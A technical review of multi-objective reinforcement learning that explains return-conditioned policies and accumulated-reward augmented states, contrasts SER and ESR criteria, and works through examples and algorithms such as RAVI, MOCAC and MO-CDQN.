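# Return-conditioned policies and accumulated-reward states for multi-objective agents

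## Agents with several objectives and the problem of choosing one step at a time

A multi-objective agent is a program that makes a series of decisions to achieve more than one goal. For example, the software that operates a reservoir should generate electricity, leave enough water for farmers in summer and keep the lake from flooding, and doing better on one usually means doing worse on another. Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains such programs by trial and error, with a separate reward signal for each objective.

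An agent with one objective can safely decide one step at a time by taking the action with the highest estimated future reward. With several objectives, often no action is best on all of them, because one leads to more electricity and another to more water. The agent could then rule out only the plainly inferior actions and take any of the others. But if it compares only the options available at its current state, a series of acceptable choices can lead to a result that is worse on some objective, and better on none, than another result it could have had.

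Commitment prevents this, meaning that the agent chooses its later actions to carry out a plan it selected at the start. Two designs build commitment into an agent. A return-conditioned policy takes as input the total reward that the agent should reach for each objective. An augmented state combines the agent's current situation with a record of the reward it has collected so far. Most of the bookkeeping is the same in both designs.

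### Return vectors and dominance

The usual model of the agent's task is a multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP. As Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define it, a MOMDP consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- the probability of moving from one state to another after each action;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
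- a discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards;
- a reward function that pays a vector at each step, with one number per objective.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its return vector is the discounted sum of its reward vectors, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Setting γ = 1 gives the undiscounted sum.

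Return vectors often have no overall ranking. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives the example of the returns (0,10), (5,5) and (10,0), where choosing the best requires knowing more about what the user wants. One return vector is clearly better than another, or Pareto-dominates it, if it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors that no available policy dominates. When chance affects the outcome, these comparisons normally use each policy's average return vector.

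With one objective, there is always an optimal policy that reads only the current state. With several, such a policy may not reach the Pareto front. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows this with an example adapted from White (1982). There is a single state, the agent goes on choosing forever, and three actions give rewards of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). A deterministic policy that reads only the state has to repeat one action. With discount factor γ, repeating the third yields 1/(1 − γ) on each objective, or 10 on each when γ = 0.9. Repeating either of the others does not dominate this, because it yields nothing on one objective. Alternating between (3,0) and (0,3), however, yields about 15.8 and 14.2 when γ = 0.9, and it dominates repeating (1,1) whenever γ is above 0.5. To alternate, the agent needs some memory of what it has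 already done.

### Utility functions, and when to take the average

A utility function turns a return vector into one number, which never falls when one objective improves and none gets worse. The simplest utility function is a weighted sum. An agent that maximizes it doesn't need to remember past rewards, because they add the same constant to the value of every option. However, it cannot reach concave parts of the Pareto front, because some other point on the front scores higher whatever the weights.

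Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with a little of both. If the three sites have illustrative returns of (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4), none dominates another. With weights w and 1 − w, the better of the single-mineral sites always scores at least 5, while the mixed site always scores 4. An owner might still prefer the mixed site, perhaps to keep two kinds of customer, but no choice of weights can express that preference.

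A non-linear utility, such as the smaller of the two totals, can express a preference for balanced totals. But the best action can then depend on what the agent has already collected, even when the state and the options are the same. In another example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent reaches a state where it can earn either (4,4) or (0,5). If it arrives with (3,3), the first option raises its smaller total to 7 and the second leaves it at 3, so the first is better. If it arrives with (5,0), the first option gives a smaller total of 4 and the second gives 5, so the second is better. This dependence on past rewards is a problem for standard methods. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, a recursion that splits the value of a policy into the immediate reward and the value of everything after it, and Hayes and colleagues show that a non-linear utility does not split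 that way.

Chance raises a further question, which is whether to average before or after applying the utility. Scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average return vector over many episodes. Expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average, over episodes, of the utility of each episode's return vector. Writing u for the utility function, G for the return vector and E for the average:

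- SER = u(E[G])
- ESR = E[u(G)]

Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to explain the difference between SER and ESR. If the employer is flexible, an early arrival makes up for a late one, and the commuter should judge a route by its average over many days, which is SER. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts separately, and the commuter should use ESR.

SER and ESR can differ widely in the mining example. Suppose the company tosses a coin at the start of each episode and sends everything to one single-mineral site or the other. This is a mixture policy, one that draws a plan at random at the start and follows it throughout. Its average return is (5,5), so with the smaller-total utility its SER is 5, compared with 4 for the mixed site. But every episode ends in (10,0) or (0,10), so its ESR is 0. Roijers and colleagues prove that when users accept such mixtures and care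 only about averages, an optimal mixture can be built from policies that are each best for some weighted sum. Concave parts of the front matter when a user rules out randomising, as a hospital might in choosing treatments, or when the outcomes of single episodes count.

ESR and SER agree when the utility is a weighted sum, but for other utilities they can lead to quite different behaviour. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation in which three employees of unequal skill share three tasks of unequal toxicity for 30 days. The utility drops steeply once a worker's monthly dose passes about 400. A policy trained for ESR rotated the workers and kept all three doses near 400. A policy trained for SER kept the two more skilled workers below the threshold and let the least experienced one take the excess. The two policies came from different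 training algorithms, which may explain some of the contrast, and the experiment used only three random seeds.

### A loss that no single step reveals

The difficulty with stepwise choice does not depend on chance, so the following example is deterministic. An agent owns vehicle A, which scores 3 for speed and 1 for safety, written (3,1). It may swap A for B, which scores (1,3). If it does, it may then swap B for C, which scores (2,1). Only the final vehicle counts, and there is no discounting.

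Suppose an agent rejects an option only when another option currently available dominates it. The agent starts with vehicle A and can swap it for B, which is slower but safer. It can then swap B for C, which is faster than B but less safe. The rule permits both swaps because neither vehicle in each pair dominates the other. The agent can therefore end up with C even though A dominates it, since C is slower than A and no safer. The agent never chooses between A and C because A is no longer available when C is offered.

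Looking ahead is of limited help. An agent that lists the possible endings A, B and C before its first move will rule out C, which A dominates, and may choose B. But if it makes a new list after the first swap, only B and C remain, and neither dominates the other, so the agent has no reason to keep to its original plan, even though that plan was sound.

Keeping a running total doesn't help either. The table restates the example as a sequence of rewards, where each reward is the change in the two scores, and lists the accumulated reward beside it. The last column will be useful later.

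| Vehicle held | Reward on getting it | Accumulated reward | Desired return still to come, if the target is B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3,1) | (3,1) | (−2,2) |
| B | (−2,2) | (1,3) | (0,0) |
| C | (1,−2) | (2,1) | (−1,2) |

After the first swap the agent can stop with a total of (1,3) or go on to a total of (2,1). If it still discards only dominated totals, it keeps both options. The total adds no information in this example, since the vehicle already determines it. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) list several cases where the state alone may be enough, including fully deterministic environments, where they say the accumulated reward is the same at every visit to a given state. This holds for the vehicles but not for White's example, which is also deterministic but has the agent returning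 to one state with different totals. The exception should therefore cover only deterministic environments where each state comes with a single total.

A fixed utility function prevents the loss if it is strictly increasing (it rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse) and the agent applies it to whole totals. Since A dominates C, such a function gives u(A) > u(C). An agent that swaps only when its utility does not fall would need u(B) ≥ u(A) to take the first swap and u(C) ≥ u(B) to take the second. Together these imply u(C) ≥ u(A), which contradicts u(A) > u(C), so the agent will not make both swaps. In the debate over coherence arguments, philosophers disagree about whether such a function is also needed to avoid losses of this sort.

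The utility function has to be strictly increasing. The smaller-total utility is only non-decreasing and scores A, B and C at 1, so an agent using it can still end with C, depending on how it breaks ties. The function also has to stay the same. An agent that puts 80% of the weight on safety at the first swap and 90% on speed at the second will trade A for B (1.4 against 2.6) and then B for C (1.2 against 1.9), because each swap is an improvement under the weights it uses at the time.

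The condition about whole totals is the easiest to overlook. Consider the utility "the larger of the two numbers, plus a tenth of their sum", which is strictly increasing. Applied to totals, it gives 3.4 for both A and B and 2.3 for C, so the agent never moves on to C. Applied to each reward separately, it gives 2 for the first swap, 0.9 for the second and 0 for doing nothing, so an agent that maximises the sum of these scores makes both swaps. Mertens and colleagues call this way of scoring "returns of scalarised rewards" and defend it for harms that happen step by step, such as the force of each collision a car has. When the vehicle matters only at the end, it leads to the same mistake as stepwise choice, even with a reasonable utility function.

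A fixed target also works. An agent whose target is (3,1) keeps A. An agent whose target is (1,3) swaps once and then stops, because another swap would take it away from the target. However, the target has to lie on the Pareto front. An agent whose target is (2,1) will finish with C, and if it scores itself by distance from the target, it will count the better total (3,1) as a miss. Designers sometimes want to penalize totals above the target. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a score that decreases above and below a set amount for an agent that should gather enough of a resource and leave the rest for others. That score is not a utility function in the sense used here, since it can fall when an objective improves.

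### Updating a target and remembering rewards

A return-conditioned policy takes the target return as an input. In the version by Reymond and colleagues, a neural network receives the current state, the desired return and the number of steps in which to reach it, and scores each action. After every step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the desired return and one from the number of steps left. The desired return is therefore always what the agent still has to collect, and the user only chooses the starting values.

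The other design keeps the policy's goal unchanged and enlarges the state. Vamplew and Foale define the accumulated reward as the discounted sum of the reward vectors received so far in the episode, and the augmented state as the environment's state combined with that sum. A policy on the augmented state can then act differently after arriving with (5,0) than after arriving with (3,3), as the smaller-total utility requires.

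The link between the two takes a few lines. Leave out discounting, and let z be the original target, m the accumulated reward and d the desired return still to come. At the start m is zero and d equals z. Each step adds the new reward r to m and subtracts the same r from d. The sum of m and d therefore never changes, and at every step

d = z − m.

A return-conditioned policy chooses its action from the state and the desired return d. For a fixed target z, the accumulated reward is m = z − d, so d and m each determine the other. The policy is therefore also a policy on the augmented state, which combines the state with m, and any policy on the augmented state is also a policy on the state and d. The network of Reymond and colleagues also takes a countdown of steps as input, so the matching policy on the augmented state needs the countdown too, but the equivalence still holds. In the table,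 an agent with target B can stop when its desired return reaches (0,0) or, equivalently, when its accumulated reward reaches (1,3).

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) state the relation for a single reward in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*. They write f(s) for the return the policy should aim at from state s. Their main theorem assumes, among other things, that f(s) = f(s′) + r, where s′ is the next state and r is the reward on the way to it. They note that a designer can enforce this exactly by adding the cumulative reward to the state. With several objectives, the same equation holds for each one separately.

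The equivalence covers only the information on which the agent acts. Commitment comes from a fixed target or a fixed utility over totals, not from the augmented state by itself, as the vehicle example showed. When outcomes depend on chance and the criterion is SER, a learning agent can fall short of the best policy even with a fixed utility and a full record of rewards, as a test problem called Space Traders shows.

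Discounting requires one correction. The desired return d has to cover the reward r that arrives now plus γ times whatever the agent earns from the next step onward, so d = r + γd′, and

new target = (old target − reward) / γ.

Suppose the target is (10,6), the discount factor is 0.5 and the first reward is (4,2). This leaves (6,4), measured from the start. But rewards from the next step onward count only half as much, so the agent must now aim for (12,8). This gives the intended total, since 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 and 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. If the agent had only subtracted the reward, its new target would have been (6,4), and reaching it would have given a total return of (7,4).

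After t steps the discounted target is (z − m)/γᵗ. The accumulated reward is no longer enough to recover it, because the agent also needs to know t. A designer can add a clock to the augmented state or store a quantity that is already rescaled. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, store a rescaled quantity they call stock. At each step, they add the reward to the stock and divide the result by γ. If the stock starts at minus the target, it equals minus the desired return at every later step, so their update is the target update with the signs reversed.

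In their simplest application, the designs differ in practice once there is more than one target. An agent that should collect five apples and has two needs three more, as does an agent that should collect three and has none. A policy that receives the target and the accumulated reward as separate inputs has to learn that these cases are alike, whereas one that receives only the difference treats them alike from the outset. Ávila Pires and colleagues use this to get many behaviours from one agent. With a reward of 1 per apple and no discounting, an optimal agent that starts with a stock of −3 collects three apples, and the same agent with a stock of −2 collects two.

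## Adding accumulated reward to the state: a two-step fairness example

With a non-linear utility, a policy that depends only on the current state can achieve as little as half the possible utility, even in a two-step problem. In an example by Vamplew and Foale, the agent starts in s₀, where every action gives a reward of (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability and leads to s₁. There the agent chooses between an action that gives (4,0) and one that gives (0,4), and the episode ends. The two numbers could be rewards for two people. To treat them fairly, the agent uses the smaller of their totals as its utility. The criterion is ESR, the average utility of single episodes.

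The agent should pick whichever vector it did not get at the first step, so that every episode ends with (4,4), a utility of 4. Vamplew and Foale define a₀ as the action that gives (0,4) and a₁ as the action that gives (4,0), so the right choice is a₀ after (4,0) and a₁ after (0,4). They reach the same utility, but the action labels in their text are wrong. They recommend a₁ after (4,0), which would give a total of (8,0) and a utility of 0. After (0,4) they recommend a₂, which their description of s₁ does not include.

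A policy that depends only on the state can't do this, because s₁ is the same state whichever reward came first. Suppose the policy chooses (4,0) with probability p. One person then gets nothing in a fraction p of the episodes that began with (4,0) and a fraction 1 − p of those that began with (0,4). Each kind makes up half of all episodes, so this happens in half of all episodes whatever p is, and the policy's ESR is always 2. Under SER, the same policy is optimal at p = ½ because its average return is (4,4), even though one person still gets nothing in half the episodes.

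### Turning the utility into an ordinary reward

The best policy is easy to spot here. For larger problems, a designer can restate the task as one with a single reward and solve it by standard methods:

1. Join each state with the accumulated reward m, which starts at zero. The state s₁ becomes two augmented states, one with m = (4,0) and one with m = (0,4).
2. Keep the environment's transitions, and add each new reward vector to m.
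3. Pay a reward of zero at every step until the episode ends, and then pay u(m), the utility of the final total.

The agent can now work backwards from the end.

| Augmented state | Utility after choosing (4,0) | Utility after choosing (0,4) | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s₁ with (4,0) | u(8,0) = 0 | u(4,4) = 4 | 4 |
| s₁ with (0,4) | u(4,4) = 4 | u(0,8) = 0 | 4 |

Each row comes up half the time, so the value at the start is also 4. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) uses the same construction with costs instead of rewards, which gives a standard decision problem with only a terminal cost.

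An optimal policy for this larger problem that depends only on the current augmented state is also ESR-optimal for the original problem. The single reward adds up to u(G) in each episode, where G is the return vector, so its average over episodes is the ESR. The augmented state also holds everything about the past that can still matter. The next state depends on the current state and action, the next total depends on m and the new reward vector, and the final reward depends only on the final total. The agent therefore gains nothing by distinguishing between histories that lead to the same state and the same m. Since a problem with one objective always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, a policy that uses the whole history can't do better than the best policy that uses only the augmented state. If the task has a deadline or discounts its rewards, the augmented state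 must also include the time step. The discount then applies to the rewards inside m and not again to the final reward.

*AETDICE* (2026) gives the agent the change in utility at each step, u(m + r) − u(m), instead of all the utility at the end. These changes add up to the utility of the total minus the constant u(0), which is zero for the smaller-total utility. For example, an agent that collects (3,3) and then (4,4) receives 3 and then 4, instead of 0 and then 7. The best policy is the same, but a learning agent gets some feedback before the end.

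Some agents store Q-values, which estimate the future return vector from each action, instead of a single value for each augmented state. The obvious rule for them is to choose the action a that maximises

u(m + Q(s, m, a)).

After a first reward of (4,0), this rule compares u(8,0) = 0 with u(4,4) = 4 and picks the right action. (With discounting, the Q-value after t steps must be multiplied by γᵗ before it is added to m.) But the rule is exact only if everything after the choice is deterministic or the utility is a weighted sum. Suppose an agent with no accumulated reward can take a sure (3,3) or a coin toss between (8,0) and (0,8). The coin toss has a Q-value of (4,4), so the rule gives it a utility of 4 and prefers it to the sure reward, which has a utility of 3. Yet both outcomes of the toss have a utility of 0. An exact rule has to average utilities instead of reward vectors. For each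 action, the agent averages the values of the augmented states that could come next, and it chooses the action with the highest average.

### Where the idea came from

Vamplew and Foale trace the term "augmented state" to Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (2006). An MDP is a decision process with single-number rewards. Geibel considers a robot that should collect as many items as possible without running out of battery. His method, AugMDP, divides the energy used so far into intervals and adds the current interval to the state. The robot learns by ordinary trial and error, with a penalty for exceeding its energy limit. Geibel presents AugMDP as new, but calls including the battery's status in the state "RL folklore".

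Economists and operations researchers had the general idea earlier. Ávila Pires and colleagues credit their version to Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 work on limiting bad outcomes, and note that Kreps had outlined a similar quantity for undiscounted problems in 1977. In Kreps's 1970s working paper *Markov Decision Problems II*, the agent keeps a "summary" of past rewards, and for well-behaved problems the best action depends only on the current state and that summary. The published version, *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II* (1977), studies when such strategies are optimal.

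A summary can be smaller than the accumulated reward. With the smaller-total utility and two objectives, the agent needs only the difference between its two totals. If it has m₁ and m₂ and goes on to earn x₁ and x₂, its utility is

min(m₁ + x₁, m₂ + x₂) = m₁ + min(x₁, x₂ + m₂ − m₁).

The first term, m₁, is the same for every action, so only m₂ − m₁ affects the choice. In the two-step example, an agent that remembers only this difference, 4 or −4, does as well as one that remembers both totals.

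The size of the state space was the main problem in Geibel's experiments. With N cost intervals, each original state becomes N states, or N × T if the agent also needs a clock for up to T steps. For 50 states, 20 intervals and 100 steps, that is 1,000 states without the clock and 100,000 with it. An agent that learns by trial and error has to visit each copy of a state separately, so every extra interval gives it more to learn. AugMDP did worst of the four methods Geibel compared on randomly generated problems with 2 to 50 states. He blamed the larger state space and the errors from rounding costs into intervals. Several other ways of training AugMDP also failed.

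### Planning over state, accumulated reward and time

An agent that already has a model of its environment can calculate the value of every augmented state without visiting it. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an algorithm for this with a guarantee on its error. It rests on an extended Bellman equation. Let V(s, m, t) be the best average utility the agent can still reach from state s with accumulated reward m and t steps left out of T. Then

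V(s, m, 0) = u(m)

V(s, m, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, m + γᵀ⁻ᵗ R(s, a), t − 1).

When no steps are left, the value is the utility of the total. Before that, the agent considers each action a, discounts its reward R(s, a) and adds it to the total, averages the value over the possible next states s′, and takes the action with the highest result. The equation applies the utility only once, to the final total, because a non-linear utility can't be split into a part for now and a part for later.

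Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods, A and B. A ride in A earns a reward of (1,0), a ride in B earns (0,1), and driving between them takes one step and earns nothing. The taxi starts in A with three steps. It can finish with (3,0), (0,2) or (1,1), and no weighted sum makes (1,1) the best. Suppose the utility is the geometric mean of the two totals, which is the square root of their product. After one ride, the taxi is still in A, with a total of (1,0) and two steps left. More rides in A give a final utility of 0, while driving to B and giving one ride there yields (1,1) and a utility of 1. So the taxi should give a ride in A on the first step and drive to B on the second, even though it is in A both times.

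The equation assumes that taking a given action in a given state always gives the same reward, which isn't true of the first step in Vamplew and Foale's example. A designer can fix this by splitting that step in two. The agent first moves at random to one of two intermediate states, each of which gives a fixed reward vector and leads to s₁. The equation then gives the value of 4 found above.

The best action can depend on the time step even when the state and accumulated reward are the same. Suppose the utility is x + y², and an agent with no accumulated reward can choose between rewards of (1,2) and (2,0). At the start of the episode, these give utilities of 5 and 2, so the first action is better. If the agent makes the choice so late that rewards are discounted to a tenth of their size, the utilities are 0.14 and 0.2, and the second action is better. This example simplifies a proof in the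 appendix of Peng and colleagues' paper. They conclude that an agent that doesn't track time can lose an arbitrarily large share of the achievable utility, but their example doesn't show this. One of the two actions in their example always yields at least half as much utility as the other, so an agent that always takes it never loses more than half.

### Rounding the total

Discounted rewards can add up to a huge number of different totals, so the algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), rounds every component of m down to a multiple of a grid size α after each step. It computes values for every state and grid point, starting with one step left, then two, and so on.

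The guarantee requires a smooth utility. For a permitted error ε, there has to be a distance δ such that moving the totals by less than δ, summed over objectives, changes the utility by less than ε. Each rounding loses less than α on each of the d objectives, so T steps lose less than T × d × α altogether. Peng and colleagues therefore set α = δ/(Td), and prove that the resulting policy comes within ε of the best possible ESR. The running time is of the order of

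|S|² |A| (dT²/δ)ᵈ,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This avoids a search through every possible history, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. But it is still exponential in the number of objectives.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation in practice. For the smaller-total utility, δ can equal ε. With two objectives, 100 steps and a permitted error of 1, the grid size is 0.005, which gives 20,000 values for each objective and 400 million pairs for each state. With five objectives, the number of combinations is about 3 × 10²³. The guarantee does not cover utilities with a sudden jump, such as one that is 1 if every total reaches 5 and 0 otherwise, because a tiny rounding error can change the result from 1 to 0.

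The experiments used a much coarser grid, with α = 1 and no discounting. In the main experiment, a taxi on a 15 × 15 map had 100 steps to serve between two and five queues of passengers, with one objective per queue. The comparison methods were a weighted sum, an earlier learning method that also tracks past rewards, and two methods that serve each queue in turn for a fixed time. The table gives average scores over ten runs for two of the five utilities.

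| Queues | Geometric mean, RAVI | Geometric mean, best alternative | Smallest total, RAVI | Smallest total, best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 0.00 |

The weighted sum scored 0 in every row because it left at least one queue unserved. RAVI also scored highest in both comparisons in a second environment, where an agent gathers resources among enemies. With a utility that steeply penalizes too much damage, RAVI scored 3.40 and the best alternative scored 1.44.

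RAVI's losses on the smallest total are odd, because an exact planner can't lose. In the same two-queue setting, RAVI found a better policy for the smallest total while optimising a similar utility, a generalised mean with exponent −10. It scored 5.279, which is exactly what totals of 5 and 6 would give, so the smallest total was 5. If rewards in this environment are whole numbers, as those totals suggest, a grid size of 1 should lose nothing. The theory therefore doesn't predict the losses, which probably come from how the program was written or run.

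Coarser grids hurt performance, and all the taxi scores fell to 0 once α reached 2. Peng and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the taxi earns a reward. Rounding down can erase small rewards. If α = 2 and an agent with a total of 0 earns 1, its total is rounded back to 0, however often this happens. With discounting, grid sizes between 0.4 and 1.2 often still beat the alternatives, although the guarantee would have required 0.0025.

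Running times ranged from 0.01 to 118.63 hours. The longest run had five queues and a utility close to a plain average. One of the methods that serve queues in turn took 0.75 hours on the same task. These times were measured on a graphics processor, which ran the algorithm about 560 times faster than an ordinary processor.

Both environments were deterministic, so a fixed list of 100 actions can do as well as any policy that tracks its rewards. The scores show that planning for a non-linear utility improves results, but the experiments don't test the ability to respond to good or bad luck, which the two-step example depends on. Peng and colleagues also describe a version that learns the model of the environment as it goes. They prove a similar guarantee for it but did not test it.

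### When the agent can do without the memory

The total reward so far doesn't need to be added to the state if the utility is a weighted sum or the state already determines the total, as the previous section showed. Vamplew and Foale also list environments that give no reward until the last step, since the total is then zero at every decision. They point out that some algorithms need the total even when the state determines it, because they choose actions by maximising u(m + Q), where m is the total. In a deterministic problem with a fixed start, the time step can replace the total. In White's example from the previous section, where the best plan alternates between (3,0) and (0,3), the agent only has to know whether the current step is odd or even.

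In other problems, how much the state space grows depends on how many histories share a total. If each of k steps gives a reward of (4,0) or (0,4), there are 2ᵏ histories but only k + 1 totals without discounting, because the order doesn't matter. For 20 steps, that is about a million histories and 21 totals. With a discount factor of 0.5, no two of these histories give the same total, so an exact record of the accumulated reward m is as large as a record of the whole history. Discounting therefore makes rounding almost unavoidable. Neural networks can also handle this many totals, but the agent still has to receive or estimate its rewards after training.

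### Effects over a day, a month and many months

So far the utility has applied to one total at the end of one episode. Some harms depend on several periods at once. In the toxic-exposure simulation by Mertens and colleagues, a large dose can injure a worker within a day, and smaller doses can do so over a month or over many months. A worker's dose each day is the toxicity of the assigned task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus some random variation. Without the variation, the daily doses are:

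| Employee (skill) | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee 1 (0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 (0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 (0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The daily and monthly utilities each add up three scores between 0 and 1, one per employee. An employee's score falls steeply around a dose of 25 in the daily utility and 400 in the monthly one. An agent trained only on the daily utility rarely moved employees from the tasks that suited their skill. If that means employee 1 on task 1, employee 2 on task 2 and employee 3 on task 3, no one's expected dose goes above 18 on any day, but employee 1 receives about 525 over 30 days, well above the monthly threshold. The daily utility doesn't account for this total because it scores each day's dose separately.

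The agent trained for ESR on the monthly utility kept all three doses near 400 by rotating the employees, but it exceeded the daily threshold on some days. Its monthly doses are about as low as an equal split allows. If all three employees receive the same average daily dose D, they handle toxicities of D/0.25, D/0.4 and D/0.8, which must add up to the day's total of 105. D is then about 13.5, or 406 over the month, so no schedule keeps all three below 400 on average. Mertens and colleagues also conclude that the problem is too hard to solve by scheduling, and that the company needs more employees or better protection.

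The equal split, however, has a monthly utility of only about 1.4 out of 3, because each worker is near the middle of the steep part of the utility curve. If employee 3 does task 1 every day and the other two alternate between tasks 2 and 3, the total is close to 2, with employee 3 scoring 0 and the others almost 1 each. The daily variation is too small to reverse this order, so the second schedule is better under both ESR and SER. The difference between the SER agent, which gave up employee 3, and the ESR agent is therefore due more to their training algorithms than to the two criteria. A designer who wants to protect employee 3 needs a different utility, such as the score of the worst-off worker.

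Mertens and colleagues also trained an agent on all three timescales together. They multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run utilities and used an evolutionary method, which tries many variations of a policy and moves towards those that score well. This agent gave employee 3 the most toxic task even more often than the agent trained for SER. They suggest that the agent can raise the product by doing well on one or two of the utilities and neglecting the rest.

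The agent needs no memory for the daily utility, since only today's dose counts, but for the monthly utility it needs each worker's total so far and the day of the month. To combine the two, a designer can treat the sum of daily utilities as one more objective and add it to the accumulated reward. The final reward can then be any function of the daily and monthly results, including their product, and the construction from the two-step example still works. Effects over 90 days, which the simulation leaves out, would need a second set of totals that carries over from one month to the next. The long-run utility is harder to include because, under SER, it applies to an average over many episodes, which no record of the current episode contains.

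## Learning with accumulated reward, and running without a reward signal

An agent cannot plan exactly when it has no model of its environment, or when there are too many combinations of state, accumulated reward and time step to list. It can instead learn from experience with a neural network that takes the state and accumulated reward as inputs. The agent doesn't have to encounter every accumulated reward, because a network that has learned what to do with (4,0) will often produce a sensible output for (4.1,0).

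The average future return vector can hide bad outcomes, as it did for the coin toss between (8,0) and (0,8), so the network also has to predict more than that average. It can predict the probability of each return vector, or the average utility directly.

### Estimating a distribution of returns

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) introduced the first algorithm to learn ESR policies for non-linear utilities, Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG). EUPG trains a network that takes the augmented state as input and outputs a probability for each action. When an episode ends, it computes the utility of the whole return vector and makes the actions from high-utility episodes more likely. The method is simple but slow, because the update discourages good actions taken in unlucky episodes and the agent learns nothing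 until the episode is over.

In 2023, Reymond, Hayes and colleagues published a method that learns during the episode, Multi-Objective Categorical Actor-Critic (MOCAC). It trains two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts the probability of each possible future return vector. After each step, the program compares the average utility that the agent can now expect with what it could expect before. Without discounting, the difference is

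E[u(m + r + Z(s′))] − E[u(m + Z(s))],

where m is the accumulated reward before the step, r is the new reward, s and s′ are the old and new states, and Z is the random future return that the critic predicts. A positive difference makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

In the two-step fairness example, suppose the agent arrives in s₁ with (4,0) and still chooses at random, so the critic predicts (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability. The possible totals are (8,0) and (4,4), which have an average utility of 2. Picking (0,4) gives a utility of 4, a difference of +2 from the average, while picking (4,0) gives a utility of 0, a difference of −2. The actor therefore learns to even out the totals.

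The critic stores its probabilities on a fixed grid of return vectors. To improve its prediction for s, the program takes the prediction for s′, multiplies each return vector by the discount factor and adds r. The results usually fall between grid points, so the program splits their probability among the neighbouring points. On a grid with a spacing of 2, for example, a certain return of (1,2) becomes an equal chance of (0,2) and (2,2). This preserves the average return but can change the expected utility. If the agent has already accumulated a reward of (1,0), its true total is (2,2), which has a utility of 2. A coarse grid can therefore make the critic misjudge the utility of a certain return, as it does here by predicting an equal chance of (1,2) and (3,2), whose utilities average 1.5.

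In *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization*, Van Remmerden, Kenter and colleagues (2024) built on MOCAC to plan repairs to Amsterdam's historic quay walls. The objectives are cost and the probability of collapse. One utility favours the cheapest plan that keeps the probability of collapse below a threshold, and the other follows a scoring method that asset managers already use. They chose ESR because a policy that only has to be safe on average could let a wall collapse in some runs. Their algorithm did better than maintenance rules based on current practice.

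### Choosing actions from the distribution

Multi-objective categorical deep Q-networks (MO-CDQN) do without the actor. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, train a network to predict a separate distribution of future return vectors for each action. The agent then chooses as follows:

1. For each action, the network gives a probability to every point on the grid.
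2. The program adds the accumulated reward to every grid point.
3. It applies the utility to the shifted points and averages the results, using the predicted probabilities.
4. It draws an action at random, favouring those with a higher average utility.

With discounting, the grid points also need the factor γᵗ, which the published formula leaves out.

The network learns from stored experience. For each stored step, the program picks the best next action, shrinks and shifts that action's predicted distribution as in MOCAC, and trains the network to match the result. The stored steps can come from an older policy or even another agent, whereas EUPG and MOCAC learn from what their current policy does. This is a large part of why MO-CDQN needs fewer steps.

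Chouaki and colleagues' argument that repeated MO-CDQN updates lead to an optimal policy has a gap. It relies on a theorem that each update shrinks the difference in average utility between any two predictions, as long as the utility is not too steep. The smaller-total utility meets this condition for any discount factor below 1, but the theorem fails for it. Suppose one prediction of the future return is (4,0) and another is (0,4), so both have a utility of 0. After a reward of (0,4), with a discount factor of 0.9, the predictions become (3.6,4) and (0,7.6). Their utilities are now 3.6 and 0, so the difference has grown from 0 to 3.6.

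A related problem is that the predicted distribution, as Chouaki and colleagues define it, depends only on the state and the action. Future rewards also depend on the agent's later choices, which depend on what it has collected. Suppose an agent has received either (4,0) or (0,4), with equal probability. It can stop with a further (3,3), or continue to a state where it picks (4,0) or (0,4). Continuing is better because the agent can finish with (4,4), for a utility of 4, whereas stopping gives 3. Across both histories, an agent that chooses well after continuing will pick (4,0) half the time and (0,4) half the time. If the network predicts this mixture whatever the agent has collected, the estimated utility of continuing is only 2, so the agent stops. Giving the network the accumulated reward as an input would solve this.

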